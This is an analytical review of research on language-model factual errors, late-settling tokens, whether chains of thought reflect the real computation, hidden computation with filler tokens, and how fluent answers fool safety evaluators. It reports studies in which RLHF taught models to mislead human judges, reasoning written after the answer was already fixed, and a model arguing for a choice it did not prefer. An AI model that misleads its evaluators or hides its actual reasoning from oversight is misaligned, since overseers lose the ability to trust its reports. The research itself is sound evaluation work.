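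DoLa has difficulty with Llama-3.1-8B because the model's early readouts are nearly uniform. DoLa's rule for choosing a layer does not help, because it selects the layer whose readout differs most from the final prediction, and that readout was the least informative. When Yu and colleagues applied the rule to the upper half of the layers, and separately to the lower half, it consistently selected the lowest layer available.

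Yu and colleagues' own method, PruneCD, makes the weak version of the model by skipping a few layers. To choose them, they first found the half of the layers whose removal did least harm to next-word prediction. From that half, they picked the layers whose removal most reduced scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They reasoned that a factual error such as "1916" for "1911" hardly affects how well a sentence reads. The results were similar without the first step, so they do not show that form and facts are handled in different layers.

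PruneCD raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's exact-match scores from 67.0 to 67.5 percent on TriviaQA and from 37.0 to 37.6 percent on Natural Questions, two sets of short factual questions. The model's accuracy on school mathematics rose more, from 77.2 to 81.4 percent, so PruneCD is probably not isolating facts.

The largest gain with PruneCD was on TruthfulQA, where a combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 37 to 79. Part of this gain comes from the scoring. The model was instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, and that reply alone counts as true but uninformative. With PruneCD, the model often gave the same reply and added a short reason, which counted as informative too. This part of the gain reflects useful explanations of uncertainty rather than recall of more facts.

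PruneCD slowed the model from 35.8 to 33.7 tokens per second, while DoLa slowed it to 30.8. PruneCD also needs more memory because it runs the complete and weakened versions of the model side by side.

### A signal at factual words

Slot-filling predicts that a wrong name should depend little on the layers that recall facts. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured something close to this. They switched off the feed-forward networks in seven consecutive middle layers and recorded how much each token's probability fell:

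δ(v) = log P(v) − log P_ablated(v)

δ is about 3.9 if the probability of "Sydney" falls from 50 to 1 percent, but 0.05 if the probability of "of" falls from 95 to 90 percent. The chosen layers were the seven that mattered most for answering trivia questions correctly. These were layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B.

In all three models, δ was near zero for function words and higher for names, numbers and answers. This is one of the clearest contrasts, but Ryu and colleagues did not compare equally predictable words. A word that is almost certain will keep a high probability even in a damaged model, so predictability may explain some of the difference.

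Tokens in false statements had unusually high values of δ more often than other tokens in the same answers. Taken at face value, this is evidence against slot-filling and fits a strong false association better, because the middle layers were raising the probability of the wrong word. However, the other tokens seem to include function words, which would lower their values whether or not any statement was false. Comparing wrong names with right names would give more convincing evidence.

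Ryu and colleagues use the signal to steer what a model writes, in a method they call DESCAPE. Measuring δ directly takes about twice as long as normal writing, so they trained a small network to estimate it. They then score each candidate token as follows:

score = log P(v) − 0.5 × max(0, δ − 3) + 0.3 if δ is between 0.5 and 3

A token with δ = 3.9 loses 0.45, and one with δ = 2 gains 0.3. This difference of 0.75 lets the second token outscore the first even if it was half as likely. The method keeps several possible continuations and chooses between them by total score.

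| Model | Facts correct in biographies | TruthfulQA, truth and informativeness | Natural Questions, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.1 → 67.2 | 44.4 → 48.5 | 10.1 → 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 → 47.9 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 0.3 → 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 → 40.8 | 39.7 → 42.2 | 11.1 → 8.0 |

Only one of the three models showed the large gain on biographies. On TruthfulQA, Llama's answers became more informative but were true slightly less often. Ryu and colleagues attribute the losses on short answers partly to longer replies, which fail exact-match scoring even when they contain the right answer. In the same tests, DoLa lowered TruthfulQA scores for Llama and Qwen and raised them slightly for Mistral.

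DESCAPE added 10 percent to writing time in a test on Llama. It can penalize true statements, since δ measures only how strongly the middle layers favor a word. Ryu and colleagues recommend it for factual prompts but have not tested it systematically on creative writing.

### How much the split explains

The difference between form and content explains how a fluent sentence can contain a wrong answer. It doesn't explain why the model outputs Sydney, which depends on what the model learned about Australia, which associations the prompt activates, and how much weight the right answer gets.

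Slot-filling is a good description of answers about things that don't exist, and probably of many answers about facts the model never learned. Yeom and colleagues found that the right answer had a probability below 20 percent in 53 to 84 percent of errors, so failed recall could explain many of them. The evidence for strong false associations shows that a model can also give a wrong name because it successfully retrieved the wrong thing.

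In either case, good grammar does not help a reader judge whether the answer is true. By Bayes' rule:

odds of truth after reading = odds before × P(fluent | true) / P(fluent | false)

If 99 percent of a model's true answers are fluent and 98 percent of its false ones are, seeing that an answer is fluent multiplies the odds that it is true by only 1.01. The opening words can be even weaker evidence, because the model writes them before it picks the word that makes the answer true or false. When a model given the same prompt writes "The capital of Australia is" and then samples the next token from its predictions, the computation up to that point is identical whether it goes on to write "Sydney" or "Canberra".

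## Whether late settling or written steps show that a model reasoned

Fluent wording is weak evidence that an answer is true, so researchers have looked for other signs that a model worked its answer out. One possible sign is how deep in the model's layers the tokens settle. If grammar tends to settle in early layers and answers in later ones, an answer full of late-settling tokens may have taken more reasoning. Another possible sign is the chain of thought, the steps a model writes before it answers.

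### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, turned settling depth into a score for a whole answer, which they call the deep-thinking ratio. They apply the logit lens at every layer while the model writes. For each token, they then measure how far the prediction at layer k, pₖ, is from the last layer's prediction, p_L, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

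JSD(p_L, pₖ) = H(m) − ½ H(p_L) − ½ H(pₖ), where m = ½ (p_L + pₖ)

H is entropy, and m is the average of the two predictions. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the predictions match and 1 when they have no token in common.

A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. If the last layer is certain of "13", an earlier layer passes this test once it gives "13" a probability of about 30 percent. Chen and colleagues call the token a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers. In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, those are layers 31 to 36. The score is a simple share:

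deep-thinking ratio = tokens that settle in the last 15 percent of layers / all tokens in the answer

The rule resembles the first crossing, because a token counts as settled even if its prediction drifts away again in later layers.

In a sample answer from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while the tokens after "+" and "=" settled in later ones. The answer, "13", also settled late at first, but it settled in earlier layers when the model wrote it again. Chen and colleagues take late settling as a sign of more thinking.

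### How well the ratio predicts accuracy

They tested the ratio on eight model variants. Six were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The others were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The questions came from the mathematics competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

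Each model answered every question 25 times. Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five equal groups by their ratio, found the accuracy of each group, and calculated the correlation between ratio and accuracy across the groups. They did the same for other measures, including self-certainty, which is higher the further a model's predictions are from an even spread over the vocabulary.

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Negative correlations out of 32 |
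|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 3 |
| Shortness | 0.594 | 3 |
| Low entropy | 0.571 | 4 |
| Average log probability | 0.527 | 5 |

Shortness is length with the sign reversed, so the correlation for length is −0.594. The deep-thinking ratio's two negative correlations were both on AIME 2024, at −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

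A correlation across five group averages can look much stronger than the relationship between individual answers. If the groups had accuracies of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 percent, the correlation would be 1, although the ratio would hardly help to pick out a correct answer. With five points, a single correlation also has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and only 12 of the 32 do. The consistently positive sign is better evidence than the size of any one correlation.

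The deep-thinking ratio's advantage over shortness depends on a single variant, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, for which longer answers were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Across the other seven variants, the paper's correlations average 0.75 for shortness and 0.68 for the ratio. Chen and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance whether short answers will be better. That is a reasonable defense of the ratio as a predictor, but a measure of reasoning should also work among answers of the same length, and they do not report that comparison.

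The ratio is a share of a solution's tokens, so the number of late-settling tokens also depends on the solution's length. In two solutions to the same AIME problem, the correct one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent, or about 710 late-settling tokens. The wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 percent, or about 3,850. Counting each late-settling token as a unit of thought would imply that the model thought more than five times as much in the wrong solution.

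Raising the effort setting made GPT-OSS-120B more accurate but lowered its ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens and needs less depth for each, and they warn against comparing ratios between models or settings. The ratio may still be informative within one setting, but it doesn't directly measure how much a model reasoned, since it can fall when the model reasons at greater length.

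The result also depends on the measure of distance between predictions. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 with Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with KL divergence. Chen and colleagues say the sign reversed because KL divergence is unstable when early predictions are nearly flat.

### Choosing answers from their first 50 tokens

Chen and colleagues also built a sampling method on the ratio, called Think@n. In ordinary majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer wins. Think@n starts 48 answers, calculates the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each, and finishes only the 24 with the highest ratios. Those 24 then vote, which roughly halves the cost. These are the accuracies for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort:

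| Benchmark | All 48 answers vote | Best half by deep-thinking ratio | Best half by self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 94.7% | 87.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

Think@n also matched or beat the full vote on all four benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Halving the compute without losing accuracy is useful, but the accuracy gains are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so two percentage points is less than one problem. Another comparison in the paper reports 90.0 percent for the full vote on AIME 2025 instead of 92.7, so the baseline varies by more than the gain. The paper's comparison also lacks a vote over a random half of the answers, which would have used the same compute.

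Fifty tokens worked about as well as the whole answer, which also makes it doubtful that the ratio measures reasoning. In the two AIME solutions, the model uses those tokens to restate the geometry of the problem before it has solved any of it, so the ratio there is not measuring the effort of reaching the answer.

### The same ratio from a different mix of words

The mix of words in a text can change the ratio by itself. Suppose that in an invented model, 5 percent of function words and 40 percent of all other tokens settle late. One text consists of 60 percent function words and another of 40 percent:

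Ratio with 60 percent function words = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.19

Ratio with 40 percent function words = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.26

The model treats each kind of token the same way in both texts. The higher score reflects a difference in style, such as writing a solution as a list of equations instead of full sentences.

The mix of words could account for some of the real differences. At the rates in the example, a 15-point difference in the share of function words would produce the whole gap between the two AIME solutions. The wrong solution is chatty, with long hesitant passages, while the correct one ends in compact algebra. A model that can solve a problem may well write more equations and fewer hesitant passages, so the word mix could help predict accuracy without measuring how deeply the model reasoned.

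Calculating the ratio separately for function words, numbers and other kinds of token would help answer this question. Chen and colleagues report only the combined ratio. Even a higher ratio within one class would have to be checked by comparing equally predictable tokens, because Riccio and Maturo found that less predictable words tend to settle later.

### Other tests of depth

Late settling is too common in some models to single out reasoning. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) measured the layer at which the logit lens's top token stops changing. In five of six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33 percent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 percent in GPT-OSS-20B.

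Much of the text in that study was repetitive because the models always chose the most likely token. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B used only 45 distinct tokens. Repetition may have made its tokens settle earlier, but it cannot explain the differences between models. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest share of tokens that settled late, even though about nine in ten of its tokens had already appeared in the same run.

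Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, also judged that the deep-thinking ratio flags too many tokens to be useful on its own. They used Chen and colleagues' two thresholds but required a token to stay settled. In three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, they looked for tokens whose final vectors were unusually informative about the correct answer. About 82 percent of these informative tokens settled late, but at most a tenth of all late-settling tokens were informative.

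Yauw and colleagues conclude that late settling is necessary but not sufficient for a token to matter to the reasoning. "Necessary" is too strong, because 37 percent of the informative tokens in one model's answers to coding problems settled early. The 82 percent figure is also hard to judge without knowing what share of all tokens settled late. If that share were 80 percent, the figure would be close to that expected by chance. Yauw and colleagues did not test the correlation with accuracy, so their study is not a replication of the main result.

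If harder reasoning took more depth, models should also use more of their layers on harder problems. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to write long chains of thought. They tested both sets of models on everyday sentence completions, school mathematics and AIME problems. By one measure, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version switched from building new features to strengthening existing ones at 67, 67 and 73 percent of its depth on the three tasks in that order, compared with 69, 73 and 73 percent for the original model. The researchers attribute the better reasoning to longer text, not to deeper work on each token.

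Some of their measures are unstable. One measure put a small model's effective depth at layer 1 for school mathematics and at layers 20 and 24 for the other tasks. But *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reached a similar conclusion by another method. In Llama and Qwen 3 models, the layers that mattered most were no deeper for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required more steps.

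Internal activity may still contain some sign of successful reasoning. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how much a model's vectors change from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change each token's vector most. In reasoning models, correct solutions tended to show more change than wrong ones, especially in mathematics. The difference was smaller on questions that mainly test knowledge. Solution length was again a strong predictor of correctness, but in Qwen3-4B the measure still separated correct from wrong solutions of similar length.

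### What written steps can add

Writing out steps lets a model do more computation in sequence. A model cannot finish a calculation in one pass if the calculation needs more sequential operations than its layers can carry out. But each token the model writes is fed back into its first layer. For example, when working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model that has written "21" as the sum of 4 and 17 can start the next operation from 21 with all its layers available.

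This explains how written steps can carry a computation, but a model can also write the same steps when it already has the answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers try to find out what answer the model would have given at an earlier point in the text.

### Answers that are ready before the steps end

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B at points throughout each chain of thought. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests knowledge, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond. To make the predictions, the researchers used a probe that combined the model's activity over all the tokens so far. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. Finally, they had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report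 whether it had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, but the answer was not clear from the text until later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

They measured the difference by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning. The result is near 0 when both rise at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B the gap between benchmarks was smaller, with results of 0.435 and 0.227. The result would also be 0 if the reader's accuracy lagged behind the probe's by a constant amount, so a low figure does not show that the text reveals everything the model has worked out.

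In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux answers, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final choice a probability of at least 90 percent throughout. One question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

The probe probably did more than work out answers the model had not reached, because the model was also accurate when forced to answer early. The later steps may still serve to check an early answer. On a question about Python, for example, the probe assigned 90 percent confidence to the answer for an older version. At step 38 the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

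Such turning points (reconsiderations, realizations and backtracking) made up 2.0 percent of the steps in answers where the model was confident throughout and 4.5 percent in the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that turning points reflect real uncertainty. The difference supports a link, but the model still wrote about one turning point every 50 steps even when it was confident throughout. The timing was also inconsistent, as turning points came after shifts in the probe in some tests and before them in others.

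The researchers also stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident enough, and used the probe's answer. On MMLU-Redux, this kept 97 percent of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and saved 68 percent of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, with a lower confidence threshold, it kept 97 percent of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even where the reasoning seemed genuine, the model wrote much of the text after it had done most of the reasoning it needed to answer.

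Some written solutions visibly reach the correct answer well before they end, so no probe is needed to detect it. *DyCon* (2026) located the first step at which the correct answer appeared. The median position was 33 percent of the way through the solution for QwQ-32B and 43 percent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with wide variation between problems. Researchers can call the remaining steps redundant because they know the correct answer, but the model didn't have an answer key and may have needed those steps to check its answer.

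Decisions to refuse a request may form even earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a classifier used a vector at the first token, before any visible reasoning, to predict whether open reasoning models would refuse or comply. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Part of the classifier's success may come from the request itself, since a plainly dangerous request makes refusal likely whatever the model writes.

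*Why2Speak* (2026) controlled for that kind of clue and found the opposite pattern in a model that could act or abstain. A classifier given only the text scored 0.63 on the same scale, and probes of the model did hardly better through the first three quarters of the reasoning, scoring 0.64 to 0.68. At the end they reached 0.976. The decision may have formed late, but the paper warns that a probe at the end can pick up a conclusion the model has just written down, so the high final score is weaker evidence than the low scores before it.

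### Steps that mean nothing

If a model's performance depended on the content of its written steps, training it on nonsense steps should ruin that performance. Stechly and Kambhampati (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers from scratch on problems whose solutions and intermediate steps a program could check. They trained some models on correct steps and others on corrupted steps unrelated to the problem.

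The models trained on corrupted steps performed about as well as those trained on correct ones, and did better on problems unlike those in training. The models trained on correct steps did much better than models trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes reached the right solution after writing invalid steps.

This is strong evidence that written steps can improve a model's answers even when the steps' meaning doesn't produce the improvement. However, the models were small, built for the experiment, and trained to reproduce nonsense. A model trained on ordinary text and meaningful solutions may depend on its steps much more, so the results don't show that large models ignore the steps they write.

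Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that calling intermediate tokens "thoughts" encourages people to assume they show how a model reached its answer. The caution is justified, but it applies to the label more than to the tokens' usefulness, since text can help a model compute without accurately describing the computation.

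### Reasoning without written steps

A more direct test is to forbid written steps. On the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, Ryan Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately. Accuracy rose to 51 percent when Greenblatt added filler, such as a run of numbers, between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem several times had about the same effect.

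The filler was part of the prompt, so the model could not use it to write down intermediate results. But the model still computes a vector at every filler token. Attention lets those vectors include information from the problem, and the model can then use them when it produces the answer. Filler placed before the problem would not help in this way, because a token cannot receive information from later ones.

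Filler does not help every model. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common benchmarks, and a commenter on the blog reported no significant gain for DeepSeek V3. Opus 4.5 gained a modest six points. It could probably have solved most of the problems it got right with filler without it, and it may have remembered some answers from training. The gain is clearer evidence of hidden computation than the total number of problems solved, because the filler contained no clue to the answer.

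Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute in, but information can only move upward through the layers, so the number of layers still limits how many operations it can do in sequence. Written steps remove that limit because each intermediate result goes back in at the first layer. They should therefore matter most on problems that need many operations one after another.

### Where the written steps do more of the work

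*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested this prediction on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It grouped problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, by the number of equations in the solution, and problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by the number of calculator operations. The model answered with and without written steps:

| Steps in the solution | MATH, without | MATH, with | GSM8K, without | GSM8K, with |
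|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Without written steps, accuracy fell steeply as solutions got longer, but with them it barely fell. Similarly, on programming tasks, accuracy dropped from 28.6 percent to zero without steps as the code became more deeply nested, but only from 95.2 to 86.2 percent with them.

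Models do much worse when they have to answer immediately, and this is the best reply to the claim that written reasoning is for show. A model that had every answer ready in advance would not do so much worse. The suppression experiments by Gurnee and colleagues also support this reply, since disrupting Claude's internal reasoning did less harm when Claude could write out its steps.

Depth is probably only part of the explanation. Written steps nearly doubled accuracy even on problems with a single equation, so they must help in other ways too, perhaps by letting the model restate the problem or put the answer in the right form. Problems with more equations may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the number of steps.

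The results agree with the contrast Boppana and colleagues found between easy and hard questions. *Long or short CoT?* (2025) reports that long written reasoning helps more on harder tasks but less in larger models. Likewise, Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer earlier in larger versions of DeepSeek-R1, which probably know more of the answers from the start. A problem may therefore require written steps in one model but not in a stronger one.

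Writing more does not always help a model solve harder problems. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on stories that require tracking what one character believes about another's beliefs. On the most complex set, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent at its lowest effort setting and 69.3 percent at its highest. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, reasoning models improved, which suggests they had been matching options instead of working through the story.

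Part of the decline may come from the test's limit on output length. Where the settings allowed, Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated at that length, so many of its wrong answers may have been unfinished. In another test, they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made the model answer. Its score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent, as one would expect if it had often run out of tokens before answering.

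## What fluent answers can hide in a safety evaluation

Evaluators who rely on a model's writing to assess its safety can miss false claims in fluent text, or think the written steps helped produce the answer when they didn't. How much these errors matter depends on what the evaluators are trying to learn.

In the simplest case, a judge, either a person or another model, reads an answer and scores it. Suppose the answer recommends the wrong drug dose for a patient with kidney disease. If the answer is clear and confident, a judge who doesn't know the right dose and has no time to look it up could miss the error.

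Other evaluations have the judge read the model's written reasoning to see how the model reached the dose or to catch a worrying motive. A tidy derivation could hide that the model guessed or left out the consideration that determined its answer.

Some tests infer a model's values from how well it writes about ethics. A model asked which of two patients should receive a transplant might weigh urgency, fairness and the chance of success in balanced prose. But it might be repeating arguments from its training text, and might choose on some other basis when it has to act.

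Good writing cannot affect the score when an evaluator checks the result without reading any prose. For example, a program can compare a multiple-choice letter with the answer key, and an evaluator can check whether an agent deleted a file by looking for the file.

### Human judges after preference training

Human judges also help train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings. Training then pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve of certain wrong answers, the language model can learn to write more of them.

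Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. In one task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote short programs. Thirty-five people hired online judged the answers, with three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run them. Both groups saw work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

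| Task, and what training rewarded | Wrong answers that judges approved | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions; a reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs; passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

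Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The middle column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in the number of errors cannot explain the increase. The judges also didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

The judges of the question-answering task had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The judges therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and their error rate of 58.5 percent was worse than chance. This result is good evidence about judges who cannot check an answer properly, but weaker evidence about those who can.

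The study also changed more than fluency. In the first task, the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable evidence, so the content of the arguments changed along with their style. In the second, their wrong programs gained approval even though they were harder to read. Text can evidently become more convincing without becoming more correct, but good prose is only one way for that to happen.

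The same study contains evidence that judges respond to substance. The students' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.49 with the results of the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem, and at 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests. They were noticing real faults, but mainly obvious ones. When Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward, the models answered more questions correctly, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. The problem came from rewarding a poor substitute for correctness, so a better judge should reduce the problem.

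A reward model is a kind of model judge. In the question-answering task, training against either reward model raised human approval much more than correctness, so neither was a reliable guide to the truth. Wen and colleagues also describe 2023 research by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained against a reward model built from users' votes learned to write longer answers of lower quality. These results may not apply to a model judge that looks up facts or runs the code before deciding, because a reward model only gives a score, while such a judge has information that the answer's style cannot supply.

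### Answering from the pattern of a sentence

A correct answer can also be misleading if the model produced it from the form of the question and would have given the same answer to a different question. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for this by separating a sentence's grammatical pattern from its meaning. They wrote the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" to match the sequence of parts of speech in "Where is Paris located?", and a model still answered "France".

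To study this under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. They then changed the wording in several ways, and also put each fact into a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, showing how often it gave the answer it had learned:

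| Wording of the prompt | Usual pattern for the fact | Pattern from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The antonyms are the most informative case. They reversed or destroyed the meaning of the prompt, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", yet the model gave the learned answer as often as with synonyms. If the model had only memorized that Paris goes with France, the second column would have been as high as the first.

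But the training data made this result likely. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague sentences, such as one stating that a place has "a fundamental association with" a country. These sentences don't specify which fact they concern, so the pattern was one of the few clues the model could learn from. Random words in the same pattern produced the learned answer only 13 percent of the time, so the pattern wasn't sufficient by itself.

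Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on judging the sentiment of short texts and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On sentiment, replacing words in the instructions with synonyms gave these accuracies:

| Model | Templates it had handled correctly | Templates it had not |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |

These gaps are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers sorted the prompts by whether the model had answered correctly with the original wording, then changed a few words and tested it again. Any model that handles some instructions less reliably than others would show a gap, whether or not it relies on grammar. The samples may also have been very small, since GPT-4o-mini's four scores on the templates it had handled correctly were 100, 50, 25 and 88 percent, which are the rounded scores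 that eight prompts each could produce.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they don't know whether those models trained on the same templates, and they tested no reasoning models. Their controlled experiment is still relevant to writing safety tests. If every dangerous case in a test uses one sentence pattern and every harmless case uses another, a model could score well by learning the patterns.

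### Moral reasoning and its imitation

Tests of ethical reasoning are especially open to this problem because the standard dilemmas and the arguments about them are all over the internet. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, relays his explanation that performance means giving morally appropriate answers, while competence means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

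One obstacle to testing competence is the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

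Readers' opinions are little help in telling careful reasoning from fluent writing. According to May, many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants also rated a language model's responses higher in quality than people's, and the gap was larger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention. The paper suggests that the model's justifications may have been more impartial and nuanced. But a quality rating doesn't show whether the nuance came from weighing the case carefully or from training on many careful essays.

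An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a reason not to infer a model's values from its arguments. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then started its answer with the option it had not preferred, and in 88 percent of cases Claude argued for that option. When they instead started its answer with a false statement or a choice that was plainly wrong for a third person, Claude argued in favor only 3 percent of the time and otherwise corrected itself or stopped.

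Just after the unwanted choice, the Jacobian lens often showed the word "BUT", a sign of conflict that didn't appear in the text. Claude may have argued for the option simply because it was already in the answer. Either way, an evaluator who read only the argument would have been wrong about what Claude prefers.

One proposed improvement is to score a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticizes existing tests for focusing on whether models match human judgments. *Position* (2026), a review of such tests, likewise found that most measure whether models reproduce the spread of human values, and few measure whether models apply moral principles correctly.

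Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, score five abilities:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case
- judging how much each one matters
- giving moral reasons for them
- combining them into a coherent judgment
- recognizing when important information is missing

Scoring reasons does not remove the facsimile problem, because a model can imitate a justification as easily as a verdict, and polished writing can sway the judge more in a longer answer. The first and last of the five abilities are harder to imitate if the test is well designed. Kilov and colleagues object that many scenarios already highlight the features that matter. The model has less to copy when a test buries those features among irrelevant details or leaves one out.

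In *Moral evaluations*, a student on a Stanford course taught by Moore and Gottlieb raised a fair objection by asking whether people could pass these tests. People also often invent their moral reasons after the fact. But Haas and colleagues want evidence of competence because they expect it to predict good performance on untested cases. For that purpose, it is enough to know whether a model's answers depend on the right facts, without settling what real moral reasoning is.

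### Varying polish and soundness separately

An evaluator can measure how much a judge is swayed by polish. The evaluator collects answers known to be sound or unsound, prepares a polished and a plain version of each with exactly the same claims, and gives each judge only one version. Here are the pass rates from an invented test:

| | Polished | Plain | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 80% | +10 points |
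| Unsound | 50% | 15% | +35 points |

This judge passes sound answers more often than unsound ones in both styles, but the gap is 65 points for plain answers and only 40 for polished ones.

Unsound answers gained 35 points from polish, which suggests that the judge is rewarding good writing as if it were good reasoning. If polish only made answers clearer, it should help sound answers and hurt unsound ones, because errors would be easier to see.

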